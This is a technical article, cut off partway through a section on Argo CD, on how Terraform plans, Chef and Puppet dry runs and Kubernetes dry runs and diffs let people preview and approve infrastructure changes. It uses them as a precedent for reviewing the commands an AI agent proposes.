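# Plan-and-apply in infrastructure tools as a precedent for reviewing AI agents' actions

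## What is plan-and-apply, and where did it come from?

Plan-and-apply is a way of changing computer infrastructure in two steps. A tool first lists the changes it would make, then makes them only after someone approves the list. The best-known example is Terraform, a program from HashiCorp. Engineers use it to manage servers, networks and databases rented from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS).

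Suppose an engineer wants a web server to run a newer version of its operating system. In the text file that describes the server, she replaces the identifier of the disk image it starts from with that of a newer image, then types `terraform apply`. Terraform prints a list of the changes it would make, while the server keeps running as before. *[Terraform docs : AWS] 04. Change Infrastructure*, one user's notes apparently taken from HashiCorp's *Change infrastructure* tutorial, reproduces such a printout. A symbol beside the server's entry means that Terraform would destroy the server and then create a replacement, and the new image identifier is marked "forces replacement". Some disk values are listed as "known after apply", because the cloud sets them only when it builds the new machine. The last line is "Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", and then Terraform asks whether to go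 ahead.

If she expected a small update to a running machine, she learns here that the old server will be deleted, normally along with any data stored only on its own disk. She can agree, or she can stop and copy the data somewhere else first.

### The terms

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks and databases in text files, from which a tool creates or changes the real ones. The text files are the configuration. In the post that launched Terraform, HashiCorp printed a configuration with two entries. One is a server with 512 megabytes of memory at DigitalOcean, a cloud company. The other is a record at DNSimple, which looks after internet domain names, and it points a web address at that server. Terraform talks to each company through a separate plug-in, the provider. (Engineers also use "provider" for the cloud company itself. Here it always means the plug-in.)

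State is Terraform's stored record of the real objects it manages. On a first run the record is empty, so Terraform proposes to create everything in the configuration. On later runs it compares the configuration with the record. The record is separate from the objects themselves, and HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state* shows how to remove a server from the record so that the server keeps running but Terraform no longer manages it.

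Drift is a difference between the real infrastructure and Terraform's record of it, caused by changes made outside Terraform. If a colleague logs in to DigitalOcean's website during an outage and doubles the server's memory, the record still has the old figure.

A plan is the list of changes that the tool proposes, and apply is the step that carries them out. In the launch post, HashiCorp changes the server's size from 512 megabytes to one gigabyte and asks for a plan. The plan has a single entry, marked with a tilde, which means that Terraform will resize the existing server without destroying it. A replacement is a change that Terraform can make only by destroying an object and creating a new one, as with the disk image above. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* has a lower-stakes example, in which the reader adds a secret key to a small object that generates random names. The plan file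 lists "delete" and then "create" for that object, with a code indicating that Terraform cannot update it in place.

Raising a server's memory and swapping its image are both one-line edits, but the first resizes the server and the second destroys it. A reader can't tell this from the edits alone, which is the main reason to compute a plan.

### Preview modes before Terraform

Programmers had previews long before cloud computing. Make is a Unix program that rebuilds software after its source files change. Its `-n` option, listed in Bell Labs' *UNIX Programmer's Manual* (Seventh Edition, January 1979), prints the commands make would run without running them. In *Make*, the paper that describes the program, Feldman recommended the option to anyone who wanted to know what make was about to do. He said it saved time because the user did not have to wait for the commands to run. He did not present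 it as a safeguard, and nobody had to approve the commands.

With `-n`, make prints the commands it would run, not their effects. Feldman's example file has a "cleanup" rule that deletes `*.o`, meaning every file whose name ends in ".o". Make would print that command as it stands, without listing the files it would delete, because the Unix shell works out which files the asterisk covers only when it runs the command.

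The same 1979 manual also describes an early approval question in the `mv` command, which moves a file and first deletes any existing file at the destination. If the existing file is write-protected, `mv` prints its permission settings and goes ahead only if the user types a line beginning with "y". Otherwise, it deletes the file without asking. Unlike `make`, which gave a preview but didn't ask for approval, `mv` asked for approval with almost no preview. The entry's "Bugs" section includes a request for an option to suppress the question, which the `rm` command already had.

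The next tools to offer previews were configuration management programs, which bring existing machines into a described state by installing packages, editing files and starting services. Puppet's *Man Page* for its agent program lists a `--noop` setting (short for "no operation") that shows what Puppet would change without changing anything. An engineer could turn on this preview, but Puppet normally runs in the background on each machine, with nobody there to approve or reject its changes.

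Chef, a competitor of Puppet, took longer to add a dry run, and its makers recorded their doubts about the feature. According to Chef's *Why “Why-Run” Mode Is Considered Harmful*, a post by Julian Dunn, users first asked for a dry run in January 2009, when Chef came out, probably because CFEngine and Puppet had one. The community argued about it for years because people who knew those tools knew their previews were unreliable. In August 2012, McLellan (2012) announced the first release candidate with the feature, called "why-run", in *Chef 10.14.0.rc.0 gem released*.

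The difficulty was that one step can change what the next step finds. In the release post, Chef's developers gave the example of a service that comes with a software package. Chef cannot check whether the service is running until it has installed the package. The developers had why-run assume, in such cases, that an earlier step would have installed whatever was missing and that the service would be stopped. They admitted that this could be wrong and advised users to keep testing on a copy of their production systems.

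Dunn later told customers to stop using why-run. He showed a recipe with two steps, one that installs a web server and one that runs a script only if the web server is present. Why-run forecasts one change, but a real run makes two. He also described a customer who ran why-run every night across a fleet of production machines. A buggy version of systemd, the Linux component that manages services, occasionally locked up when Chef queried it for running services, so the nightly previews kept breaking servers even though they changed nothing. Dunn was writing as product marketing, and the post steers readers towards Chef's own testing tools, so it should be read with some caution. But anyone can work through the two-step recipe and see that the forecast is wrong.

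### Terraform and CloudFormation

Mitchell Hashimoto, HashiCorp's co-founder, had described the idea behind Terraform in a blog post in 2011 and invited anyone to build it. In an account that HashiCorp published later, he recalled that nobody did, and that the company released Terraform 0.1 itself in July 2014. (He remembered that version as supporting only AWS and DigitalOcean. The launch post's own examples also use DNSimple and Heroku.)

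Terraform had plans from the start, and its launch post has a section on them that calls the feature "critical". HashiCorp claimed that no similar tool had offered this before, which is true only if "similar" excludes Puppet and Chef, which already had dry runs. The new part was the link between preview and execution. The launch post promised that a user could save a plan to a file and apply that file, and Terraform would then do only what was in it. A Puppet user who had read a preview still had to start a fresh run that didn't use it.

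The approval prompt came later. In the launch post, `terraform apply` starts creating the server at once, and users have to run `terraform plan` if they want a preview. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, running apply without a saved plan now makes Terraform compute a new one and ask for approval before making any changes.

Plan-and-apply spread slowly at first. Hashimoto remembered Terraform's downloads as mostly flat for the first 18 months. AWS had its own infrastructure-as-code service, CloudFormation, in which the user submits a template describing a group of resources, called a "stack". On March 29, 2016, AWS (2016) announced change sets for CloudFormation. The user submits a modified template or new settings and gets back a change set, which lists the resources that CloudFormation would add, modify or delete. The user can prepare several change sets for one stack before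 choosing one to carry out. AWS said that customers previously could not see the specific changes before submitting them.

### What the pause is for

Dunn also complained that why-run has Chef check its own changes, whereas an auditor wants one program or team to make a change and a different one to check it. This objection would hold even if every forecast were right.

Terraform has the same weakness, since one program both computes the plan and carries it out. But the plan is a text that someone other than its author can read beforehand, and HashiCorp's tutorial suggests reviewing it with the team. An AWS workshop makes this review part of the routine. An engineer submits an edit as a pull request, a proposed change to shared files that colleagues can inspect and comment on. After the merge, HashiCorp's hosted service makes a plan and waits until someone opens it and presses "Confirm &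 Apply". In the workshop, the same learner merges the edit and confirms the plan, and a team that wants a second person involved has to make that a rule.

Separating the steps also leaves a record. A saved plan is a file that, according to HashiCorp's tutorial, contains the Terraform version, a snapshot of the configuration, the state before the change, and each object's values before and after. If someone keeps the file, the team can check weeks later what the approver had in front of them. However, the file holds passwords and keys in plain text, even those marked as sensitive in the configuration, and HashiCorp warns users never to commit it to version control, the shared history where teams normally keep such records.

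Above all, the pause lets the user stop a change before it happens. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* explains that CloudFormation changes a stack only when the user decides to execute the change set. If a script turns off all prompts and supplies neither a saved plan nor an explicit instruction to skip approval, Terraform treats the missing approval as a refusal, and the command fails.

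With the `-auto-approve` option, however, Terraform applies its plan without asking, even if the plan deletes resources. HashiCorp recommends that anyone who uses this option in automation create and review a plan first. Terraform also applies a saved plan without asking, because it treats being given the file as approval. This is sensible if a person has read the file, but a script can supply a file that nobody has opened, and Terraform cannot detect this. Whether anyone reviews a plan therefore depends on the team's workflow.

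### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by issuing commands and reading their results. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to find out why a website is slow. The agent lists the running processes, reads a log, edits a setting, restarts a service and checks the response time, choosing each command based on the last result. Many agents come with an approval prompt, which shows a person the command the agent is about to run and asks whether to allow it.

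An agent's approval prompt resembles Terraform printing its plan and waiting for approval. The two can be the same when the agent edits a Terraform configuration, because Terraform computes a plan from the agent's edit as it would from a person's. Most commands have no such plan. If an agent proposes to delete `*.o` and the prompt shows only the command, as make did in 1979, the reader can't see which files would be deleted. An agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one also can't list all its changes at the start.

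Agents can also propose changes faster than people can follow them. An engineer who writes a configuration by hand may produce a few plans a day, while an agent that proposed a command every ten seconds would ask its supervisor for 360 approvals an hour. People who use `mv` have wanted to turn off its much less frequent confirmation prompts since the 1970s. Plan-and-apply developed around changes that arrive slowly enough for a colleague to read and that a tool can work out in advance. Many of an agent's changes come with no forecast, so it is unclear whether people can review them the way they review plans.

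## How does Terraform make a plan, and what does approving one guarantee?

An online shop keeps its orders in a database. A server runs the shop's website, and one of the server's settings holds the database's network address, so that the website can find the orders. An engineer wants to encrypt the database's storage. At the cloud company in this invented example, customers can choose encryption only when they create a database. The engineer changes `false` to `true` on the `encrypted` line of the configuration:

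```
resource "examplecloud_database" "orders" {
  name      = "orders"
  encrypted = true
}

resource "examplecloud_server" "shop" {
  name          = "shop"
  database_host = examplecloud_database.orders.address
}
```

The `database_host` line refers to the database's `address`, and Terraform fills in the value once it is known. The engineer has changed one word, but both objects will have to change, and Terraform has to work this out before anyone can approve the changes.

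### Making the plan

HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a document for provider developers, describes how Terraform's main program and the provider share this work. The main program has no built-in information about databases or servers. It calls a fixed set of functions in the provider, which communicates with the cloud.

Terraform starts from its state, the record from its last run. That record may be out of date, so Terraform calls the provider's `ReadResource` function, which fetches the database's current settings from the cloud. If a colleague has changed a setting by hand, the provider returns the real value and Terraform plans from that. Sometimes the cloud returns the same setting in a different form, such as text with different spacing. The provider should then return the version already on record, because otherwise the difference in spacing could trigger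 changes elsewhere.

HashiCorp describes Terraform's reading of the current infrastructure as "best effort". Some settings are write-only, meaning the cloud accepts a new value but never returns the current one, so the provider can't tell if someone has changed it. The cloud may also have features that the installed version of the provider can't read. Users can also skip the reading with the `-refresh=false` option, and then Terraform plans from its saved record alone.

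Next, Terraform drafts the new version of each object. For each setting, it takes the value in the configuration if there is one, and otherwise keeps the current value. The draft for the database sets `encrypted` to true and keeps the old address, since the configuration doesn't mention an address.

The provider's `PlanResourceChange` function then turns the draft into a forecast. It reports that encryption can't be changed on an existing database, so Terraform will have to replace the database. The cloud will assign the new database's address while creating it, so the provider replaces the old address in the forecast with an unknown value. The server's setting refers to that address, so the setting becomes unknown too. The provider can still forecast that it can change the setting without replacing the server.

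If the configuration gives a value, the provider's forecast must contain exactly that value, or the existing one if the difference doesn't matter (such as a difference in spacing). A provider can choose values only for settings that the configuration leaves empty, and only if it has declared in advance that it may fill them in. So if the configuration sets `encrypted`, the provider cannot mark it as unknown and choose its value later.

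Terraform then prints the plan:

```
  # examplecloud_database.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "examplecloud_database" "orders" {
      ~ address   = "db-4471.internal" -> (known after apply)
      ~ encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        name      = "orders"
        # (3 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

  # examplecloud_server.shop will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "examplecloud_server" "shop" {
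      ~ database_host = "db-4471.internal" -> (known after apply)
        name          = "shop"
        # (5 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

### After approval

After the engineer approves the plan, Terraform starts making the changes and fills in the values that were still unknown. It works through the objects in order of dependence, the database before the server, and calls `PlanResourceChange` again for each one, now with real values for everything the object depends on. HashiCorp calls the forecast from before approval the initial planned state and the later one the final planned state.

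The database depends on nothing else, so its final plan matches its initial one. Terraform deletes the old database, and the provider creates the encrypted one with a function named `ApplyResourceChange`. Suppose the cloud gives the new database the address `db-5120.internal`. Terraform puts that address into the server's configuration and has the provider plan the server again. If the final plan agrees with the initial one, Terraform calls `ApplyResourceChange` for the server, and the provider changes the setting. Terraform saves the values the provider returns, and the next run starts from them.

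Nobody is asked about the final plan. The engineer approved the initial one, and Terraform checks mechanically that the final one keeps to it. The rules for that check, and for the result, are short:

| Value in the initial plan | In the final plan | In the result |
|---|---|---|
| Known, such as `encrypted = true` | The same value | The same value |
| Unknown, such as `address` | Still unknown, or any value of the right type | Any value of the right type |

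"Type" here means something like text, a number, or true/false, so an unknown address can become any text. A known value must stay the same in both comparisons, and if the provider breaks a rule, Terraform normally reports an error.

Terraform compares the two plans before the provider touches the object, so this check can prevent an unapproved change. It compares the result with the plan only after the provider has made the change, so this second check can't prevent one. If the result doesn't match, in HashiCorp's code, Terraform reports "Provider produced inconsistent result after apply" and still saves what the provider returned. It skips the second check if the provider has already reported another error, because that error probably explains any mismatch.

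Terraform also compares the plan with the provider's report, not with the cloud itself. If a faulty provider created an unencrypted database but reported an encrypted one, the comparison would find nothing wrong. Terraform would detect the mistake only if a later `ReadResource` call picked it up.

According to HashiCorp's *Resource Lifecycle*, earlier versions of Terraform gave the provider's apply function the current state and the list of changes but not the configuration, which made it harder for a provider to alter the changes while applying them. Later versions also pass in the configuration, so Terraform relies more on the comparisons it makes afterwards.

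The configuration may also turn out to be invalid after approval. Terraform has the provider check the settings before planning, but the provider can't check values that aren't known yet, so Terraform repeats the check once it has them. If the server accepted only addresses of a certain form, the engineer might not learn this until the new database was already running.

### Why an update cannot quietly become a replacement

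Engineers care most about whether Terraform will delete something, so it matters that the provider can't switch to a different action after approval. Suppose an engineer approves updating a server to use a new database's address, but the database is on another network and only a newly built server can use that address. When the provider plans the server again, the final plan calls for a replacement, which the provider can't carry out because the engineer approved an update.

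In HashiCorp's code for the apply step (version 1.4.7), Terraform compares the two actions and stops with the error "Provider produced inconsistent final plan". According to the rest of the message, the provider changed the planned action from Update to DeleteThenCreate, which is a bug in the provider. The server keeps running with its old settings.

Terraform allows the planned action to change in only one case, when an update turns out to be unnecessary. For example, if the cloud happened to give the new database the old address, the server's setting would already be right and Terraform would leave it alone. Any other change of action is an error, including a change in whether a replacement deletes the old object before or after creating the new one. In that case, the error message describes the mismatch as a bug in Terraform.

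The rule also prevents an approved replacement from becoming an update, even though an update is less destructive. If an unknown value might force a replacement, a well-written provider has to plan the replacement, because it can't switch to one during the apply. Some plans therefore propose deleting objects that would have survived if the engineer had made the changes in two separate runs.

A known value that changes between the two plans causes the same error. In *I am getting " Error*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a user's plan contained the fingerprint of a software package, a string calculated from the package's contents. The final plan had a different fingerprint, so Terraform stopped. Most likely something rebuilt the package after the initial plan, in which case the provider named in the message was not at fault. The error still protects the approver, who would otherwise have approved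 one package and got another.

This protection is limited because the error comes in the middle of the run and Terraform doesn't undo what it has already done. In the example, Terraform has already deleted the old database by the time it finds that the server would need replacing, and the server still has the old address. The website is down until someone steps in.

The other limit is that the provider determines what counts as an update. `ApplyResourceChange` can send any requests to the cloud, and Terraform checks only the values that come back. A provider could delete an object and create a new one in a step labelled as an update, as long as it had marked the values that would change, such as the object's identifier, as unknown. An approver who saw an identifier listed as "known after apply" under an in-place update would have reason to ask about it.

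### The exemption for older providers

HashiCorp exempts many providers from part of these rules. Its original toolkit for writing providers, `terraform-plugin-sdk`, is older than the rules, which arrived with Terraform 0.12. When a provider built with that toolkit breaks a rule, Terraform often only logs a warning. HashiCorp's *Data Consistency Errors* acknowledges that developers may never see these warnings, since most people run Terraform with logging off.

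The exemption began as a way to keep existing providers working. A reply in the forum thread *Context around the log entry* explains that Terraform 0.11 had no way to represent an empty value. The software that connects the old toolkit to newer versions puts placeholders where the configuration has nothing, so the plan differs from the configuration even though nothing is wrong. Treating every mismatch like this as an error would have broken providers that worked well enough.

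HashiCorp's own example, in which a provider stores the word "value" in capitals, is just as harmless. But Terraform can't distinguish a change in capitalization from a difference that matters. Suppose the provider in the shop example used the original toolkit, and the cloud ignored the request for encryption. The provider would return `encrypted = false`, Terraform would log a warning that nobody was likely to read, and the engineer would see a message that the apply was complete. She might find out on her next run, when the plan proposed replacing the database again for the same reason.

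The mismatch can also cause an error in another object that uses the changed value, because Terraform planned that object before the value changed. The error message then names the wrong provider, according to a comment in Terraform's code. HashiCorp says this often leads to confusing bug reports to people who can't fix the problem.

The exemption for providers built with the original toolkit does not cover the comparison of actions, at least in the code for version 1.4.7. An update that becomes a replacement therefore stops the run even with an older provider. With these providers, the guarantee is weaker for the known values in the result.

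This affected a lot of infrastructure. In *tolerating it because the provider is using the legacy plugin SDK*, the forum user douglasnaphas asked why these warnings kept appearing in a project that had only ever used Terraform 1.2.6 and 1.2.7, both much newer than 0.12. Someone replied that the AWS provider, which is very large and mostly old, still used the original toolkit for many types of object, and that users could do nothing about the warnings. Provider developers can switch the errors back on for one type of object at a time, and HashiCorp encourages them to do so when testing.

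### Reading the plan line by line

With these rules in hand, the engineer can work out what her approval covers.

The line `examplecloud_database.orders must be replaced` means that Terraform will delete the old database and then create a new one. The symbol `-/+` shows this order, which is the default according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. The `create_before_destroy` rule in the configuration would reverse it. The plan has no line about the orders stored in the database, and the reviewer should assume that they will be deleted with it unless she copies them first. She also has no guarantee that the cloud provider will succeed in creating the new database after the old one is deleted.

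When a plan shows `address = "db-4471.internal" -> (known after apply)`, the reviewer knows only that the new address will be some text. She can't tell from the plan whether the server will be able to reach it.

Suppose she approves the line `encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement`. If the provider follows the current rules, either it reports the new database as encrypted or she gets an error. With an older provider, she should check the encryption herself. The note `# forces replacement` identifies the edit that causes the deletion. If she reverts that edit, the old database stays.

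The line `examplecloud_server.shop will be updated in-place` means that Terraform will not delete this server and build another. If the provider then requires a replacement, the run stops. An in-place update can still interrupt service, because a provider may need to restart a machine to change a setting.

On its own, the line `database_host = "db-4471.internal" -> (known after apply)` gives her as little information as the address line did. But the configuration requires the setting to equal the database's address, and the provider has to follow the configuration in the final plan too. So if she reads the configuration alongside the plan, she knows that the server will point at the new database, though not what its address will be.

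The line `(5 unchanged attributes hidden)` stands for settings that Terraform leaves out to keep the plan short. Their values are known, so the same rules cover them, and the provider is not allowed to change them during the apply.

Terraform summarizes this plan as `Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.` The total is three for two objects because Terraform counts the replacement as both an addition and a deletion. The line would be identical if Terraform were adding a new server, adjusting the database and deleting something unrelated. Someone who reads only this line learns that Terraform will delete one object, but not that the object is the database that holds the orders.

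### Applying directly and applying a saved plan

All of this applies to the plan that Terraform carries out, which may not be the plan that the team reviewed. Suppose the engineer runs `terraform plan` on Monday and sends the output to a colleague, who approves it. On Tuesday she runs `terraform apply`. Terraform makes a new plan from Tuesday's configuration and infrastructure, prints it and waits for her answer. Her colleague's approval doesn't restrict what this plan can contain. If someone removed a second server from the configuration overnight, the new plan will delete that server too, and only she has a chance to notice.

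In its instructions for `terraform plan`, HashiCorp calls a preview like Monday's "speculative". It warns that other changes in the meantime might lead to a different result, and advises users to check the final plan again before applying it.

To hold Terraform to the reviewed plan, the engineer has to save it. On Monday she runs `terraform plan -out tfplan`, and her colleague reads the plan with `terraform show tfplan`. On Tuesday she runs `terraform apply tfplan`, and Terraform carries out only that plan, without prompting for approval. She can't add planning options at this point, such as a request to replace one more object or a new value for an ordinary variable, because the file already contains the results of those decisions.

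The new address is still unknown in the saved plan file, and Terraform makes a final plan for each object during the apply and compares it with the saved one. Some inputs may also be supplied only at apply time, because Terraform never writes the values of "ephemeral" variables, such as short-lived passwords, to a plan. In HashiCorp's code for version 1.13.3, the file lists the names of variables whose values Terraform will need at apply time. A reviewer can't approve values that don't appear in the plan, so she has to trust whoever supplies them.

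### What the saved file contains

The saved plan file is a zip archive. HashiCorp's code stores in it snapshots of the configuration and the state, along with the file that pins the exact version of each provider. According to HashiCorp's notes for programmers, the snapshots let Terraform detect that something has changed since it made the plan and refuse to apply it. Terraform also rejects any plan file created by a different version of Terraform.

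HashiCorp publishes the format for the list of changes. It has fields for each object's action and values, the drift Terraform detected, the time of planning, and the settings for the team's state storage. If an error interrupts planning, Terraform flags the file and will not apply it.

The action recorded in the plan file binds Terraform. The file also has a field for the reason behind the action, such as "replace because cannot update", but HashiCorp specifies that this is for the user's information and never affects the apply step. Another field holds data that the provider stores for its own later use. Terraform returns this data to the provider unchanged, and no other program is meant to interpret it. A reviewer can therefore read the provider's forecast but not everything the provider will use during the apply step.

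A saved plan file can hold passwords in plain text, so a team has to guard it as carefully as the passwords themselves. HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration* describes two ways to keep secrets out of the file. Ephemeral values need Terraform 1.10 or later. Write-only arguments, which pass a secret to an object without storing it, need version 1.11 or later and a provider that supports them.

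Terraform treats a saved plan file as already approved and applies it without a prompt, so anyone who can replace the file with another saved plan can have their own changes made. A team that keeps its plans in shared storage between review and apply needs to control who can write to that storage as well as who can read it.

### Who controls the forecast

The engineer could have described her edit to colleagues, in good faith, as a small security improvement, because it looks like one. The plan would still list the database for deletion, because Terraform and the provider worked out the effects of her configuration from the real database, not from her description. The same would be true if an AI agent had made the edit and attached a reassuring summary.

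The person who proposes a change can indirectly influence the plan. The configuration names the providers, so switching to a different provider or version can change the program that makes the forecast. Running the plan with `-refresh=false` can make it ignore recent changes to the real objects. A reviewer should therefore know which providers produced the plan and which options the command used.

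Within those limits, the approved plan restricts what Terraform can do during the apply step. If the plan says Terraform will update the server in place, and the provider later needs to replace it, the run stops. The reviewer may have to repair a half-finished change, but Terraform will not have replaced a server that she only agreed to update.

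## What do Kubernetes dry runs and diffs show?

Terraform can ensure that a change follows an approved plan partly because one program makes the plan, carries it out and waits for the result. Kubernetes divides this work among several programs, so its previews cover less than Terraform's plans do.

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs on a group of machines, known as a cluster. An engineer writes a description of an object she wants, such as twelve copies of a program, and submits it to the cluster's API server, which checks and stores it. Separate programs called controllers compare the stored descriptions with what is running and make changes until they match. If the description specifies twelve copies and only ten exist, a controller creates two more, and a scheduler finds a machine for each. The API server has usually reported success before the controllers finish,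 which means only that it stored the description.

### Client-side and server-side dry runs

Engineers normally reach the API server through a command-line program, `kubectl`. The command `kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml` submits the descriptions in that file. Adding `--dry-run=client` makes kubectl print the object instead of submitting it, much as `make -n` prints commands without running them.

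Until 2018 Kubernetes had only a client-side dry run. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that this version skips every check that only the server can make. For example, users can add their own types of object to a cluster, but only the server has the naming rules for them, so the client-side dry run accepts invalid names. It also can't show the object that the server will produce from the description. The server fills in empty fields, other software in the cluster may overwrite some values, and merging an edited list into an existing one can leave the entries in an unexpected order.

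For a server-side dry run, kubectl sends the real request with an added parameter, `dryRun=All`. *KEP-576* (2018), the design proposal for this feature, sets the goal of finding out whether a request would succeed, and with what result, without carrying it out. In *Create dry-run query parameter on CREATE/UPDATE/PATCH/DELETE handlers*, Pelisse (2018), one of the developers, asked for the parameter to be added to the server well before the rest of the feature. He worried that a newer kubectl would send a dry-run request to an older server, which would carry it out.

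The option names also caused trouble. Plain `--dry-run` ran the client-side version. The server-side version, `--server-dry-run`, often did what people expected of a dry run but was too hard to find, according to the proposal's later notes. In version 1.18, the developers began phasing out both options in favour of `--dry-run=client` and `--dry-run=server`.

### What the server does with a dry-run request

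Suppose the online shop from the Terraform example runs its checkout program on Kubernetes, and an engineer submits a new description of the program with `--dry-run=server`.

The server first checks who she is and whether she may make this change. According to Kubernetes' *API Overview*, a dry run requires the same permissions as the real request, so a team can't use these rules to let someone preview a change without also letting them make it. Terraform mostly needs to read from the cloud to make a plan, so a team can run `terraform plan` with credentials that can't change the infrastructure.

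Next the server merges her edit into the existing object and fills in default values. The additions can be extensive. In a tutorial on how the server handles requests, Polencic has readers create a single running program with a one-line command and then read the object back. The object now has a policy for fetching the program's software, a policy for looking up network names and an access token, none of which the reader specified.

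The request then goes through admission, a series of checks that can change an object or refuse it. Some checks are built into the server, and others are webhooks, programs that the cluster's operators supply and the server calls over the network. A mutating webhook can alter the object, for example by adding a logging program beside every copy of the checkout. A validating webhook can only accept or reject the object, and might reject any program without a memory limit. The server runs the mutating checks first, so the validating checks apply to the altered object. It also checks that the object still has the right format for its type.

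In a dry run, the server now skips storing the object. It returns the object it would have stored, or the error the engineer would have received from a real request. For example, if she tries to create an object under a name that is already taken, she gets the usual "already exists" error.

Some values in a dry run's response are unreliable. The server generates each object's unique identifier at random and may pick a network address for a new service, and the real request will probably produce different ones. Kubernetes' documentation also warns against relying on any field that a mutating check sets. Terraform would print "known after apply" for such values, but a Kubernetes dry run can return an ordinary-looking address that the service will never have. The original dry-run proposal would have left the random identifier and generated name blank to avoid this confusion.

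### Checks with side effects

An accurate preview has to run Kubernetes' admission checks, but some of those checks change the cluster. The built-in quota check deducts the requested amount from a team's allowance as it examines the request. Another check, NamespaceAutoProvision, creates a namespace (a named group of objects) when a request refers to one that doesn't exist. If these checks treated a dry run like any other request, previewing a change could use up a quota or create a namespace.

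Kubernetes' developers could adapt the built-in checks for dry runs, but not the webhooks, which other people write. So they required each webhook's configuration to declare support for dry runs. The proposal called this setting `dryRunnable` and had it default to false. The released version uses a field called `sideEffects`, which the operator sets to `None` if the webhook never has side effects, or to `NoneOnDryRun` if it suppresses them when a request is marked as a dry run. If a dry run would trigger a webhook with neither setting, the server refuses the request without calling the webhook.

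A dry run can therefore fail on a change that would have gone through, only because somebody installed a webhook without the declaration. The developers accepted such failures to avoid unwanted effects.

Kubernetes guarantees that dry runs have no side effects, but for webhooks this depends on the accuracy of each webhook's `sideEffects` declaration. The server can't check whether a webhook that declares `None` really has no side effects. Even an accurate declaration doesn't rule out every accident. Chef's nightly previews locked up servers, though anyone would have declared them harmless.

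### kubectl diff

A dry run returns the whole object, which can be hundreds of lines long. `kubectl diff` fetches the live object (the description the server currently stores), sends the new description as a server-side dry run, and prints the lines that differ between the two results. Because the server has processed the new description, the diff includes defaults and changes made by webhooks as well as the engineer's own edits.

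kubectl compares one object at a time, sending a separate request for each object in a file because the API can't accept several as a single transaction. When one object depends on an earlier one, its dry run doesn't include the result of the earlier change. For example, if a file defines a new type of object and then an object of that type, the dry run of the object returns an error because the server never stored the type. In the same situation, Chef's why-run would assume a result and Terraform would mark a value as unknown.

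At first, `kubectl diff` also didn't show deletions made by pruning, an option of `kubectl apply` that deletes objects whose descriptions are no longer in the files. The developers listed this as a missing feature in 2019.

### One changed line, twelve restarts

The shop's checkout program runs as twelve copies. Its description includes these lines:

```
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: checkout
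spec:
  replicas: 12
  template:
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: checkout
        resources:
          limits:
            memory: 512Mi
```

A Deployment is an object that describes a set of identical copies, and everything under `template` describes one copy. Each may use up to 512 mebibytes of memory (about half a gigabyte). The program has been running out, so the engineer changes the limit to `2Gi`, two gibibytes, and runs `kubectl diff`. Shortened, the output is:

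```
-  generation: 7
+  generation: 8
...
           limits:
-            memory: 512Mi
+            memory: 2Gi
```

The generation is a counter that the server raises when the specification changes, so the edit itself is one line. The output is correct, and all the checks passed.

She runs `kubectl apply`, and kubectl reports that the Deployment is configured. The Deployment controller then has to replace all twelve copies because the edit is inside the template. By default it does this gradually, allowing up to a quarter more copies than requested and up to a quarter fewer available ones. So it creates three new copies, stops three old ones and creates three more.

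The file doesn't say how much memory to reserve, so Kubernetes reserves the full limit for each new copy, which is now two gibibytes instead of half a gibibyte. Kubernetes sets this reservation when it creates the copies, not when it stores the Deployment, so the diff didn't show it. If no machine has two gibibytes unreserved, the scheduler can't place any of the six new copies. The controller can't stop more old copies either, because at least nine must keep running. The shop's checkout then has nine working copies instead of twelve until someone frees up memory, adds machines or reverts the edit.

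A memory quota might not have produced a warning. Kubernetes counts memory against the quota when a controller creates the copies, so a dry run of the Deployment can pass even if the team doesn't have enough quota left for them.

Changing `replicas: 12` to `replicas: 13` would also be a one-line edit, but it would start one more copy without replacing the others. To tell these two edits apart, a reviewer has to know that changing anything under `template` triggers a replacement. Terraform's plan would have marked the template edit "must be replaced".

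The preview is limited by design. According to the documentation for Knative, a project that adds its own kinds of service to Kubernetes, a server-side dry run doesn't trigger controllers, start copies, or contact outside systems. So if the engineer mistypes the program's image version, the diff shows the mistyped version as a valid change, and she finds out when the new copies fail to start.

| Problem in the submitted file | Client-side dry run | Server-side dry run |
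|---|---|---|
| The name breaks a rule that only the server knows | Missed | Caught |
| A validating webhook forbids the object | Missed | Caught |
| The image doesn't exist | Missed | Missed, unless a webhook checks for it |
| No machine has enough free memory | Missed | Missed |

### What approving a diff commits Kubernetes to

Approving a diff doesn't restrict the request that follows. `kubectl diff` doesn't save a file that `kubectl apply` could carry out, and the server doesn't store the result of the dry run. If an engineer edits the file after a colleague approves the diff above and then applies it, the server processes the new request without checking it against that diff. It also doesn't check whether a mutating webhook sets a different value the second time. Terraform, by contrast, would stop with an error if a known value changed between its two plans.

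Kubernetes has a partial safeguard. Every object has a `resourceVersion`, a marker that changes whenever the stored object does. If a client includes the version it last read, the server refuses the request with a "409 Conflict" error if the object has changed since. Clients that overwrite a whole object are supposed to include the version, but clients that send a patch, as `kubectl apply` does, may leave it out. The check covers only the stored object, not the requested change, so it would catch a colleague's edit to the Deployment after the review but not a request for eight gibibytes where the reviewer saw two.

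The two tools also differ in when an apply finishes. A Terraform provider typically waits for the cloud to finish creating a server, while the Kubernetes server responds once it has stored the description. To check whether the twelve new copies are running, the engineer needs another command, such as `kubectl rollout status`.

Some Kubernetes deployment tools add a step closer to Terraform's. Carvel's *Diff stage* documentation describes how one of them, kapp, shows a summary table of the objects it will create, update or delete. Another column shows how kapp will make each change, including whether it may replace an object that it can't update. kapp then prompts the user to confirm. The table still lists operations on stored descriptions, so the twelve restarts would appear as one update.

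### How Argo CD makes its diffs

Argo CD is a widely used tool that deploys to Kubernetes from Git, the version-control system where many teams keep their configuration. It compares the configuration in Git with the live objects in the cluster, shows the differences on a web page and labels the application "OutOfSync" if there are any. Updating the cluster to match Git is called a sync.

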